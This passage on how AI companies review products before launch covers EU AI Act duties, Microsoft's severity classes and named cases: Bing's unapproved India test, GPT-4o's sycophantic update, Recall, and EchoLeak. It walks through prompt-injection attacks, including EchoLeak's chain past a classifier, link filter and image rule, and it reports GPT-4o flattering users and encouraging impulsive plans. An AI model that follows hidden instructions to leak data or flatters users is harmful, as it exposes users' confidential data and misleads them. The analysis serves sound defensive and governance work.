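Most of the checks described so far are company policy, and a company can change its own policy. In the European Union, the AI Act makes some checks a legal duty. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the strictest rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, give these dates:

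| Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work or in education, with limited exceptions |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data |
| 2 August 2026 | Companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI, disclose deepfakes and mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it |
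| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; end of a grace period for marking content from older products |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit decisions, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

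Developers of the largest general-purpose models have further duties, which the Omnibus did not delay (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Under Article 55 of the Act, they must evaluate their models, including with adversarial testing, and assess and reduce society-wide risks. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to mandating the tests in the frontier frameworks. Microsoft now runs its first round of tests on any model that falls under such laws.

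No general rule requires an ordinary AI product to get official approval before launch. The mail assistant would have to tell people when they are dealing with AI and mark the text it generates where the Act requires this, but writing e-mail is not a high-risk use. If its developers added a feature that ranked job applicants, that use would probably be high-risk. From December 2027, the company would need a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, before it could sell the feature. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) also mentions technical documentation, a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after launch.

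The Act's high-risk uses overlap with those Microsoft considers sensitive, and Microsoft uses its Sensitive Uses reviews to spot early that a product may fall into a regulated category. Cowork's refusal to assess employees may also help keep it out of such a category, since managing workers is on the Act's high-risk list.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to test for discrimination. A company usually needs to know people's ethnicity or religion to find out whether its product treats them differently, but European law tightly restricts the use of such data. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use it to find and correct bias. According to Mondaq, other providers, and the organisations that use their systems, may now do so where strictly necessary.

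Companies also have a reason to launch before the 2027 deadline. According to Legal 500, the high-risk rules will generally apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. A recruitment tool released in November 2027 could therefore avoid the conformity assessment for as long as its developers made only minor changes. This exemption may not last long for an AI product, but the company would have to recognise when a new model or tool counted as a significant change.

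## Who decides whether a product ships, and what happens when reviewers object?

Most products still have unresolved review findings when the product team wants to launch. Someone has to decide whether any of them is serious enough to hold up the launch, which often means weighing a definite delay against a harm that may never happen.

### From a finding to a decision

A reviewer rates the finding's severity, and the product team tries to fix the cause. If it can't, it adds a mitigation that makes the attack less likely to work or less damaging, and the reviewer tests again. If the weakness remains, the team can ask for an exception, which is usually temporary permission to miss a requirement. A named manager can instead sign a risk acceptance, a recorded decision to ship with a known weakness. If the product team and the reviewer disagree, they escalate the dispute to more senior people,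 and then someone approves or refuses the launch.

A good risk acceptance records what the testers found, how often the attack worked and who could get hurt. It also needs an expiry date, because otherwise the weakness tends to stay in the product after the people who remember it have changed jobs. For an AI product, a new model or tool should end the acceptance early. The manager who signs must have the power to delay the launch, since signing is a formality without it.

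### How Microsoft rates flaws in AI products

Microsoft calls its severity rules a "bug bar". Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote an early supplement for machine learning, and Microsoft announced a full set of classes for AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). The table paraphrases some of the current classes.

| What an attacker can do | Severity |
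|---|---|
| Use prompt injection to steal another user's data or act in their name, with no click from the user | Critical |
| Do the same, but only if the user clicks at least once | Important |
| Copy a confidential model by studying its answers | Critical |
| Reconstruct confidential records from the training data | Important |
| Find out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
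| Extract the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Not a vulnerability |

Microsoft uses these classes to sort flaws that people report to its security response centre, which processed more than 11,000 submissions in 2025. For online services, Microsoft says it always prioritises fixing important and critical flaws. The classes also inform the company's central list of risks, which it uses before and after release, but they do not set a severity level that blocks a product from shipping.

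The classes also don't account for how often an attack works. Staff consider how easy a flaw is to exploit, but an injection that succeeds nine times in ten starts in the same class as one that succeeds once in a hundred.

The distinction between flaws that need no clicks and those that need one is questionable for agents. A team could presumably lower a flaw's rating from critical to important by adding an approval button, and Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* allows a similar reduction for some server flaws that need a user's involvement. The distinction made sense when the click meant opening a strange attachment, which a careful person might refuse to do. But people who use an agent click "approve" repeatedly, and Microsoft's red team has often bypassed that safeguard.

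Microsoft does not assign severity ratings to harmful content. It decides only whether a report of, say, hate speech or encouragement of self-harm is in scope for investigation, taking into account the depth of the answer and whether the information was already available. It describes this as an emerging area and says the categories may change. For now, a manager deciding what to fix first cannot use the bug bar to compare a chatbot that encourages self-harm with one that leaks training data. Ordinary mistakes, such as the mail assistant sending a salary list to the wrong person, seem to fit neither list, because there is no attacker and nothing offensive in the text.

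### Who approves a launch

AWS News describes the final security review at AWS as "required and non-negotiable". It also reports that AWS encourages employees to escalate possible security problems and that the security team meets the company's leaders every week, so disagreements can reach them. Although the review itself is mandatory, the account does not say which findings may stay open or who can accept the risk.

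Google reviews models and applications separately. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, a Launch Review forum approves model releases. Google says applications go through its launch software, central expert risk reviews and several forums for particular kinds of application. A council of senior managers and board members advises on the long-term risks of very advanced AI.

An injection flaw in the mail assistant could get through both of Google's review routes. The model forum might approve the model expecting each application to limit what it can do, while the application reviewers assume that an approved model resists hidden instructions. To prevent this, the model's approval should list the attacks that still work, so that application reviewers know what they have to contain.

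At Microsoft, assessment teams examine the test results and mitigations at each release checkpoint. Microsoft describes much of this work as guidance to product teams and doesn't say in its case studies who could have refused the release, so it's hard to tell whether a reviewer's objection stops a launch or is only something for the product's managers to consider.

### Four decisions about the mail assistant

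Suppose the mail assistant has one unresolved finding. A customer emails to ask for a price list, and the user tells the assistant to reply with the list attached. This request activates the file search, and hidden instructions in the customer's email make the assistant attach a confidential contract too. The approval window shows both files, but some users don't notice the contract.

The developers train the model on the attack and mark outside text more clearly, which cuts the attack's success rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, but they can't get it any lower. In a trial, one user in five approves the extra file, so about 0.2 percent of attacks lead to a leak. Microsoft would probably rate the flaw as important because the user has to click.

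If users send a million such replies each month, and one in 1,000 of the messages they answer contains the attack, the company can expect about two leaks a month. The table compares four possible decisions.

| Decision | What customers get | Expected leaks a month | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the launch | Nothing yet | 0 | There may never be a complete fix to wait for |
| Remove the feature | An assistant that cannot attach files | 0 | Users have to attach files themselves |
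| Limit the release | The full assistant, for 2 percent of users | 0.04 | The trial reveals little about this attack |
| Accept the risk | The full assistant, for everyone | 2 | Customers bear most of the harm |

A limited release greatly reduces the harm, but managers can easily misread the result. Over three months, the small group would face about 60 attacks, and there is an 89 percent chance that none would cause a leak. A trial without leaks would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the full release is safe. Phased releases like Copilot Cowork's are much better at revealing common problems.

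The estimate assumes that attackers will keep behaving as they do now. On that assumption, accepting the risk might look reasonable for a service that sends a million replies. But if word spreads that the trick works and attacks become ten times as common, there will be 20 leaks a month. The manager who accepts the risk also has a launch date to meet, and the people whose contracts leak don't know about the finding.

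Removing the feature is the best choice here because it stops this leak entirely and users lose only a few seconds per message. The team could restore attachments once the sending code requires the user to pick each file. Blocking the whole product would make sense if the flaw affected something the assistant can't do without, such as reading mail.

### Bing in India: a test without approval

Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models. In a 2023 document for the British government, Microsoft said the companies had set up the process in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. It said GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had been through the process.

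In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the New York Times, in an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had been told Microsoft did not have the board's approval. According to Kokotajlo, the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

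Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he told the New York Times that Microsoft had looked further and found small tests that used an early version of what became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but approved them later. Shaw's correction is the best evidence for Kokotajlo's central claim, because Kokotajlo's own account was second-hand.

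Fortune (2023) reported that test users in India seem to have encountered the chatbot's hostility months before its public launch in February 2023. That month, it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Semafor noted that Microsoft did not at first reveal the Indian test or what it had learned from it. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of launching the chatbot so early, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

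OpenAI's directors were poorly informed too. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book extract by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not tell them about the Indian test. It says he also told them that the joint board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

Similar claims came up in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI over its change to a for-profit company. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When lawyers asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that OpenAI's board had been extremely concerned that the company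 released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Both witnesses have interests of their own, since Murati now runs another AI company and Zilis works for one of Musk's. The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about the company's structure, so the verdict does not settle who was right about the safety board.

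Two changes would make such a board harder to bypass. The rules could count any test on members of the public, however small, as a release, because participants can get hurt just as easily as later customers. The company could also enforce approval in software, so that its servers block outside access to a model until the board has recorded a decision. Engineers would then not have to take an executive's word that someone else had granted an exemption.

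### GPT-4o: uneasy testers and good numbers

In April 2025 OpenAI followed its process but still made the bad decision to release an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened.

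The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy.

The automated tests looked good before launch. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of people using the old one, and the new version's users seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged it. Managers gave the encouraging figures more weight than the testers' vague objection and launched the new version.

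OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later described the launch as "the wrong call".

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was to give the automated tests and the A/B test more weight than the human testers' judgement. The A/B test was also a particularly poor way to detect sycophancy. People often enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic model could score higher because of the behaviour that made it harmful.

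This case doesn't show that a tester's unease should always stop a launch. Outsiders heard about it because the testers were right, and OpenAI does not say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. A more practical rule would be to delay the launch for a day or two while someone turns the objection into a test. Engineers could have given the old and new versions a few hundred messages from people with bad plans and counted how often each version encouraged those plans.

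OpenAI's launch-blocking safety tests had mostly covered harm by malicious users, and it had used measures of problems such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It changed its rules, promising to treat personality, reliability and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test results look good. It also added sycophancy tests and planned a trial phase for volunteers before some launches.

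### What the Cyber Safety Review Board found at Microsoft

In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, which looked at a broader problem than any single launch. It examined how hackers linked to China had read the e-mail of senior American officials. The hackers had used a stolen Microsoft signing key, created in 2016, to get into the accounts of more than 500 people at 22 organisations.

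The board concluded that the break-in was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. It recommended that the company's leaders consider telling teams to put off new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

A pre-launch review of a new feature would probably not have prevented this attack, because the weakness was an old key that Microsoft should have retired. But the same engineers often build new features and maintain old systems, so a company that always puts the next launch first will neglect maintenance. The report is therefore good evidence about Microsoft's priorities at the time, but weak evidence about the quality of its launch reviews.

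Microsoft accepted the criticism. In May 2024 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in a memo to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, even if that meant delaying new features. The following month Brad Smith told a congressional committee that the company took responsibility for every problem the board had identified. He also said cybersecurity would determine one-third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses.

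The change in pay gives leaders a personal reason to care about security, but the incentive is weaker than it sounds. Individual performance determines only part of the bonus, and senior executives at Microsoft receive most of their pay in shares, whose value depends much more on sales and growth than on security.

### Deadlines, pay and staff who object

Incentives also affect the managers who make ordinary launch decisions. Suppose a manager will receive a $20,000 bonus for launching a product on time. The product has a known flaw with a 5 percent chance of costing customers $2 million, in which case the manager would lose $50,000 in later pay. On average, launching costs customers $100,000, while the manager gains $20,000 and loses only $2,500. With that much to gain, even a sensible, fairly honest manager could find many reasons to think the flaw was minor.

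Penalties for security problems can backfire as well. Managers who lose pay for every serious finding have a reason to argue that findings are not serious, or to keep reviewers away from the weakest parts of the product. It is safer to reward results that managers can't easily improve by hiding problems, such as fixing known flaws by the agreed date. An independent reviewer should confirm the fixes and control the severity ratings.

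A fixed launch date can reduce the time for testing even when nobody wants to skip it. Before the first release of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI's team for catastrophic risks had only about a week for its tests, according to a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal carried. A company representative said that managers had expected a tight schedule and had agreed to launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the team found anything alarming in the new one. A week is short for testing a new model, but the fallback was a good idea because managers find it much easier to reject a version when they have another one ready to release.

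Employees who think a decision is wrong can also go over their managers' heads or speak in public, though this has sometimes put their own money at risk. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, as a result. After the agreements became public, OpenAI said it had never taken back shares in this way, would not do so, and would release former employees from that obligation.

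Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of AI companies then published an open letter asking for an end to such agreements and for anonymous ways to report safety concerns. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for employees to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who advised the group, pointed out that whistleblower laws typically protect people who report illegal acts. Launching a risky AI product is often legal, so an employee who objects may have no protection.

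California has since filled part of this gap with SB 53, a law that took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain safety staff for reporting catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would probably not protect a tester who warned that the mail assistant leaks contracts.

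For ordinary products, then, protection depends mostly on the company's own policy. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy in the year to June 2026, partly to cover concerns about AI. But a whistleblower hotline is most useful for reporting misconduct, and most disagreements about a launch are between people acting in good faith. Companies could handle these disagreements better by recording the reviewer's objection verbatim in the launch record and requiring the approving manager to answer it in writing. At OpenAI, this would have required someone to explain why a good A/B test result was enough to override testers who disliked the model's behaviour.

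### The US government and the timing of releases

In 2026 the US government also began to influence when the most capable models reach users. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licence, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is close to one in practice.

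On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days may not feel free to refuse a government request, even if compliance is voluntary.

Early access could improve safety, because government specialists know things about weapons and cyberattacks that company testers don't. But the new framework's rules are not public, and in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). So outsiders can't tell which findings would lead the government to ask for a delay, or whether commercial and political interests affect its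 requests.

The effect on launch dates depends on when the 30 days begin. The access may add no delay if government testers work alongside the company's own, but it could add a month if they wait for the finished model. Either way, companies that build on these models have to plan for interruptions. If the government had the mail assistant's model withdrawn, the assistant's developers would need a replacement within hours and would be tempted to switch to whatever model was available. They should choose a second model before launch and run the same injection tests on it.

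## Do pre-launch reviews work?

Reviews take staff time and delay launches, so a company needs to know whether they make its products safer. The most direct evidence would come from comparing similar products that received different amounts of review. If the more thoroughly reviewed products had fewer or milder flaws after launch, and outsiders had searched both groups equally hard, the reviews probably helped. A record of the flaws that reviewers kept out of released products would also be useful, as long as it described the flaws and didn't just count them.

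Companies publish very little of either. The best-known comparisons are Microsoft's, and they are about 20 years old.

### Microsoft before and after the SDL

The early figures mostly count security bulletins, Microsoft's announcements of fixes. Windows Server 2003 was the first Windows release that Microsoft developed with large parts of the SDL, so the company compared it with Windows 2000. It also compared bulletins for SQL Server and Exchange before and after a service pack (a large bundle of fixes) that followed a security push. The first three rows of the table come from a 2004 post by Microsoft, and the last from a company report covered in Computerworld's *Microsoft*.

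| Products | Period | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days | 40 serious bulletins | 9 | 78% |
| SQL Server 2000, before and after the service pack | 15 months each | 13 bulletins | 3 | 77% |
| Exchange 2000, before and after the service pack | 21 months each | 7 bulletins | 1 | 86% |
| Windows XP and Windows Vista | First year | 129 flaws | 66 | 49% |

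These falls are large and probably not due to luck. If the Exchange service pack had made no difference, each of the eight bulletins would have been equally likely to come before or after it, and the chance of one or none coming after would be about 3.5 percent. But Microsoft chose which products to report, and Lipner and Howard acknowledged in 2005 that the samples were small and that conclusive claims would be "premature".

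The size of the improvement also depends on what Microsoft counted. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* reports 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a 61 percent fall. Microsoft (2005) counted serious flaws, several of which can share a bulletin, and reported a 63 percent fall in the first year. Windows 2000 came out before Microsoft had formal severity ratings, so staff had to rate its bulletins afterwards.

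Other things changed between the two periods. Microsoft began releasing fixes monthly, which may have led it to combine more of them in one bulletin. Its bulletins for all products fell from 72 in 2002 to 45 in 2004, even though many of those products predated the SDL. Companies were also slow to adopt Vista, which gave attackers less reason to study it. Both outside analysts interviewed by Computerworld doubted the value of counting bugs but thought Vista was an improvement on XP.

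Mozilla, which makes the competing Firefox browser, raised a more basic objection in *Critical Vulnerability in Microsoft Metrics* (2007). It argued that the number of known flaws probably depends more on who is looking and how skilled they are than on how many flaws exist. Microsoft's public counts also left out flaws that its staff and hired testers found after release, which it fixed in service packs without listing. If Microsoft's staff got better at finding flaws before outsiders did, the public count would fall even if new products had just as many flaws when they shipped.

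Mozilla preferred to measure how long users were exposed, and cited a Washington Post analysis covering 2006. That year, attack code for known, unfixed critical flaws in older versions of Microsoft's Internet Explorer was public for 284 days, compared with nine for Firefox. This measure favours Mozilla, but it is closer to what users care about.

A better comparison uses the same test on both products. In Microsoft's ten-year history of the SDL, Lipner cites the security researcher Dan Kaminsky, who used fuzz testing, which feeds a program large numbers of damaged or unexpected inputs. Kaminsky found 126 exploitable flaws in Office 2003 and only 7 potential ones in Office 2010, a 94 percent decrease. Using the same test largely removes Mozilla's objection about who is looking. However, Microsoft had added a lot of fuzz testing to the SDL by then, so its engineers had probably already fixed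 most of the flaws this kind of test can find, and other kinds may not have fallen as much.

When outsiders reported a flaw in an old product, Microsoft also tested whether the attack worked on the version still in development. Lipner and Howard report that planned changes to Windows XP Service Pack 2 would block a significant number of attacks that worked on earlier versions, but they don't give the number. The test is informative because engineers had planned the changes before they knew about those attacks.

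This is decent evidence that the SDL made Microsoft's software safer. It is much weaker evidence that the final review helped, because the SDL also included training, better tools, safer default settings and changes to the compiler (the program that turns source code into software), and none of the comparisons separates their effects. Microsoft's central team thought threat modelling was the most valuable part, and saw the final review's penetration test more as a way to judge readiness than to find flaws. Google's results from its secure frameworks also suggest that changing how engineers build software works better than inspecting it at the end.

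### What independent studies find

Independent researchers have mostly studied open-source projects, whose code and review comments are public. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, examined packages from npm and PyPI, two large public collections of reusable code. They used an automated tool to score each project from 0 to 10 on practices such as code review, then compared the scores with the number of flaws outsiders had reported.

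Code review was among the four most important practices in the models, but the models explained only 9 to 12 percent of the variation in reported flaws. Packages with higher overall scores also had more reported flaws. Good practices are unlikely to cause flaws. Well-run packages are often popular, so more people examine them, and they make it easier to report a problem. The tool also checks only whether someone other than the author approved a change, and a colleague can approve a change without reading it.

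*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025), a later study of npm, also measured how quickly projects fix flaws in the outside packages they use and how quickly they update those packages. Code review was again strongly associated with the results, but whether the association was good or bad depended on the outcome.

The quality of review seems to matter more than the number of reviewers. *SeRe* (2026) summarises a study by Thompson and Wagner of 3,126 open-source projects, which found a strong correlation between thorough review and fewer vulnerabilities. The number of reviewers made little difference. If the same is true of launches, one reviewer with enough time would check the mail assistant better than three hurried ones.

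Even experienced reviewers miss security flaws. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) describes a study of Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, that compared 516 code reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one. The researchers chose these cases for comparison, so the counts do not measure how often reviewers miss flaws. Reviewers did better when they spent longer on a change, and worse when the change touched many parts of the code. The paper also describes a study of ten popular JavaScript projects, in which reviewers raised security problems in only a small share of proposed changes, but developers fixed most of those problems during the review. This is direct evidence that reviews stop flaws, although nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have used.

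These studies cover the review of individual code changes, which is narrower than a launch review. They suggest that careful reading by another person helps, but they provide little evidence on whether a questionnaire or a final meeting does.

### How many launches do reviewers stop?

The companies prefer to publish how much reviewing they do. Microsoft's nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews and 100 red-team operations show that it puts real effort into checking its products. But a company could double both figures without making its products safer, by reviewing trivial features or splitting each operation in two.

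A more useful record would show how many launches reviewers approved unchanged, approved after changes, delayed or refused. Microsoft's 2026 account of its release process gives no such totals, and AWS, Google and Meta don't seem to have published them either. Microsoft does describe some changes, such as the stricter child-safety filter on its image model, but it selected those cases itself. It also says that the team behind a sales and support agent on its website halts deployment if automated test results fall below a set standard, but it doesn't say how often that has happened.

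At least one company, Meta, already has data of this kind. Its FTC order requires it to record the outcome of each privacy review, so it could publish yearly totals without collecting anything new.

Approval totals would still be hard to interpret. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a British financial regulator that studied change advisory boards, the committees that approve major technology changes at financial firms. The boards approved more than 90 percent of the changes they reviewed, and some rejected none in 2019. The regulator questioned whether they were effective. A board that rejects nothing may be approving changes without scrutiny, or it may be so strict that teams fix everything before they apply. Distinguishing the two would require checking how many approved changes later went wrong.

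### Windows Recall: outsiders do the threat modelling

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, the same month that Nadella told employees to put security ahead of new features. Recall takes a screenshot of the user's computer every few seconds, extracts the text and saves it in a searchable database. Microsoft planned to release it on 18 June with a new line of Windows computers.

Researchers who tried an early version of Recall found that its database was easy to steal. Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024) reported that the database held everything in plain text. Willison (2024) summarised a test by the researcher Kevin Beaumont, who ran common data-stealing malware on a computer with Recall. Microsoft's security software detected the malware, but its automatic response came too late to stop the theft. By 6 June a free tool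 called TotalRecall could extract the database, according to SC Media.

The next day Microsoft announced that it would turn Recall off by default and encrypt the data. Users would also have to confirm with their face or fingerprint that they were at the computer before they could see the data (Windows Central's *Microsoft addresses Windows Recall backlash, promises to fix security issues*). Less than a week later, Microsoft dropped the June release and decided to offer Recall first to volunteers who test early versions of Windows (The Record's *Microsoft shelves Recall feature release after security uproar*). The general release came in April 2025, about ten months late.

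A threat model should have caught the problem, because a single file containing everything a person has typed or read is an obvious target. A penetration tester with Beaumont's malware could have confirmed it in an afternoon. Microsoft has not said whether it ran either check on Recall before the announcement. Reviewers may have assumed that Recall added little risk because malware on a computer can already read the user's files, or they may have objected and a manager overruled them. Both are guesses, but the first would be an easy mistake to make. It would be a mistake because malware can normally steal only what is on the computer when it arrives, whereas Recall would give it months of history, including messages the user had since deleted.

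Early testing by outsiders caught a basic design flaw in Microsoft's Recall before launch. But Microsoft learned of the flaw only a few weeks before the launch, when fixing it was much more expensive than it would have been at the design stage.

### EchoLeak: each defence had a gap

EchoLeak, a flaw that let an outsider steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an e-mail, was in a product that customers were already using. Aim Labs reported it in January 2025 and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw had a critical severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it and that customers did not need to do anything (SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*).

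Microsoft had clearly foreseen this kind of attack, because Copilot had several defences against it. The case study *EchoLeak* explains how the attack got past them one after another. The e-mail evaded the classifier that looks for hidden instructions. Copilot removed suspicious links but missed the one used in the attack, which was in a less common format. The link was for an image that the user's software fetched automatically, so the request could carry stolen data without the user clicking anything. A rule limited which sites images could come from, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would pass the request on.

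The technique was not new either. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft's threat model may well have listed "data leaves in an image address", which would have covered it. The failure was more likely in testing. The classifier, the link filter and the image rule may each have passed separately, but Microsoft may not have given a skilled tester time to defeat all three in sequence. This is inference, since Microsoft has not published the tests it ran on this part of Copilot.

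Microsoft's 2026 report describes improved classifiers, better marking of outside text and tighter permissions, but does not say whether EchoLeak prompted any of them.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

An audit log records who opened which file, so that a company can investigate a theft or show that it protected personal data. In July 2025 Zack Korman, who works at the security training company Pistachio, found that Copilot could read a file without the log recording it if he asked for a summary without a link to the file. He says in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he noticed the problem by accident while testing his company's software, so ordinary users had probably triggered it too.

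An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read confidential files without leaving the usual record in the logs. It also weakened the main defence against failures that get through review, because investigators rely on those logs to find out what happened.

A simple test should have caught the missing log entries. For every way Copilot can open a file, a tester asks it to do so and confirms that the log has an entry. STRIDE classifies this problem as repudiation. Microsoft must have run some tests, because the log worked for normal requests, but it apparently did not vary the wording of those requests enough. In ordinary software, a function that opens a file can log every access. Copilot's log entry seems to have depended on whether the answer included a link, and therefore on the model's behaviour.

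Microsoft finished the fix in August. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) then repeated the trick and found that the log listed the files. Korman was unhappy with how Microsoft handled his report. Microsoft rated the flaw "important" but gave it no CVE, the number that identifies a flaw in the main public catalogue, and told him it did not plan to inform customers. He later learned that Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. If so, the failure after launch was worse than the failure before launch, because the gap stayed open after Microsoft had been told about it.

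Microsoft wrote in its 2026 report that a separate internal system had recorded the missing activity, so investigators could search more than 90 million log entries. It said they found no evidence of customer harm or confirmed exploitation. This is reassuring, but outsiders can't check it, and a dishonest employee's request for a summary looks much like an honest one. Datadog Security Labs later found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, was not logging some administrative actions listed as logged in its documentation. The two gaps are different, but both suggest that Microsoft tested its logs less thoroughly than its features.

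The case also affects how anyone can measure review. A researcher who counted Copilot's flaws in the public catalogue would miss this one entirely.

### Meta's chatbot rules: the reviewers said yes

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, on what the company's chatbots could say. Its examples of acceptable behaviour included romantic or sensual conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers.

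The relevant check was a responsible-use review of the rules. Unlike in the three Microsoft cases, there is public evidence that the right kinds of specialists took part and approved the result. More testing against the rules would not have helped, because a tester who followed them would have passed a harmful reply. Perhaps nobody read all 200 pages closely, or each department assumed another had dealt with children's safety. Meta has not said which. A reviewer who started with a 13-year-old user and asked what the chatbot should never say to her would have been more likely to notice the problem than one who checked the text section by section.

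### Invisible successes and the second line of defence

Defenders of review can fairly object that lists of failures are misleading, because the public hears about the flaws that reached users but not about the ones reviewers caught. Suppose one company's products start with 1,000 serious flaws, and its reviewers catch 95 percent. Another company's products start with 100, and its reviewers catch half. In both cases 50 flaws reach users, so the two companies have the same public record even though the first has far better reviewers. The second matches it because its engineers introduced far fewer flaws.

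A company can estimate how many flaws its reviewers miss by having a second team search the same product without seeing the first team's list. Suppose the mail assistant's reviewers find 40 flaws and the second team finds 20, including 10 that the reviewers also found. The reviewers caught half of what the second team found, so they probably caught about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of around 80. The real total is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. Even so, this estimate would be a much better measure of review quality than the number of reviews, and a company could make one for a few products a year.

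Companies don't expect review to catch everything, and they also rely on monitoring and phased release. Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that software would probably never ship without flaws, and that new attacks would appear even if it did. Product teams therefore had to prepare before launch for reports of flaws.

Suppose a customer reports that the mail assistant has sent a contract to a stranger. Staff would first turn off attachments for everyone, which is faster than finding the cause. They would then search the logs for other messages with files the user had not chosen, tell the affected customers and fix the code. Afterwards they should add the attack to the regression tests and work out why the review missed it. Lipner and Howard recommend similar follow-up, such as improving a scanning tool or reviewing a whole section of the product again.

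Microsoft now has playbooks for AI incidents on 13 topics, and staff rehearse them. It also built a system that searches Copilot's logs for attacks such as prompt injection and memory poisoning, as they happen and afterwards. Much of its information still comes from outside the company. Its security response centre received more than 11,000 reports in 2025, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28 percent of reported cases as not a vulnerability, so sorting outsiders' reports also takes a lot of work.

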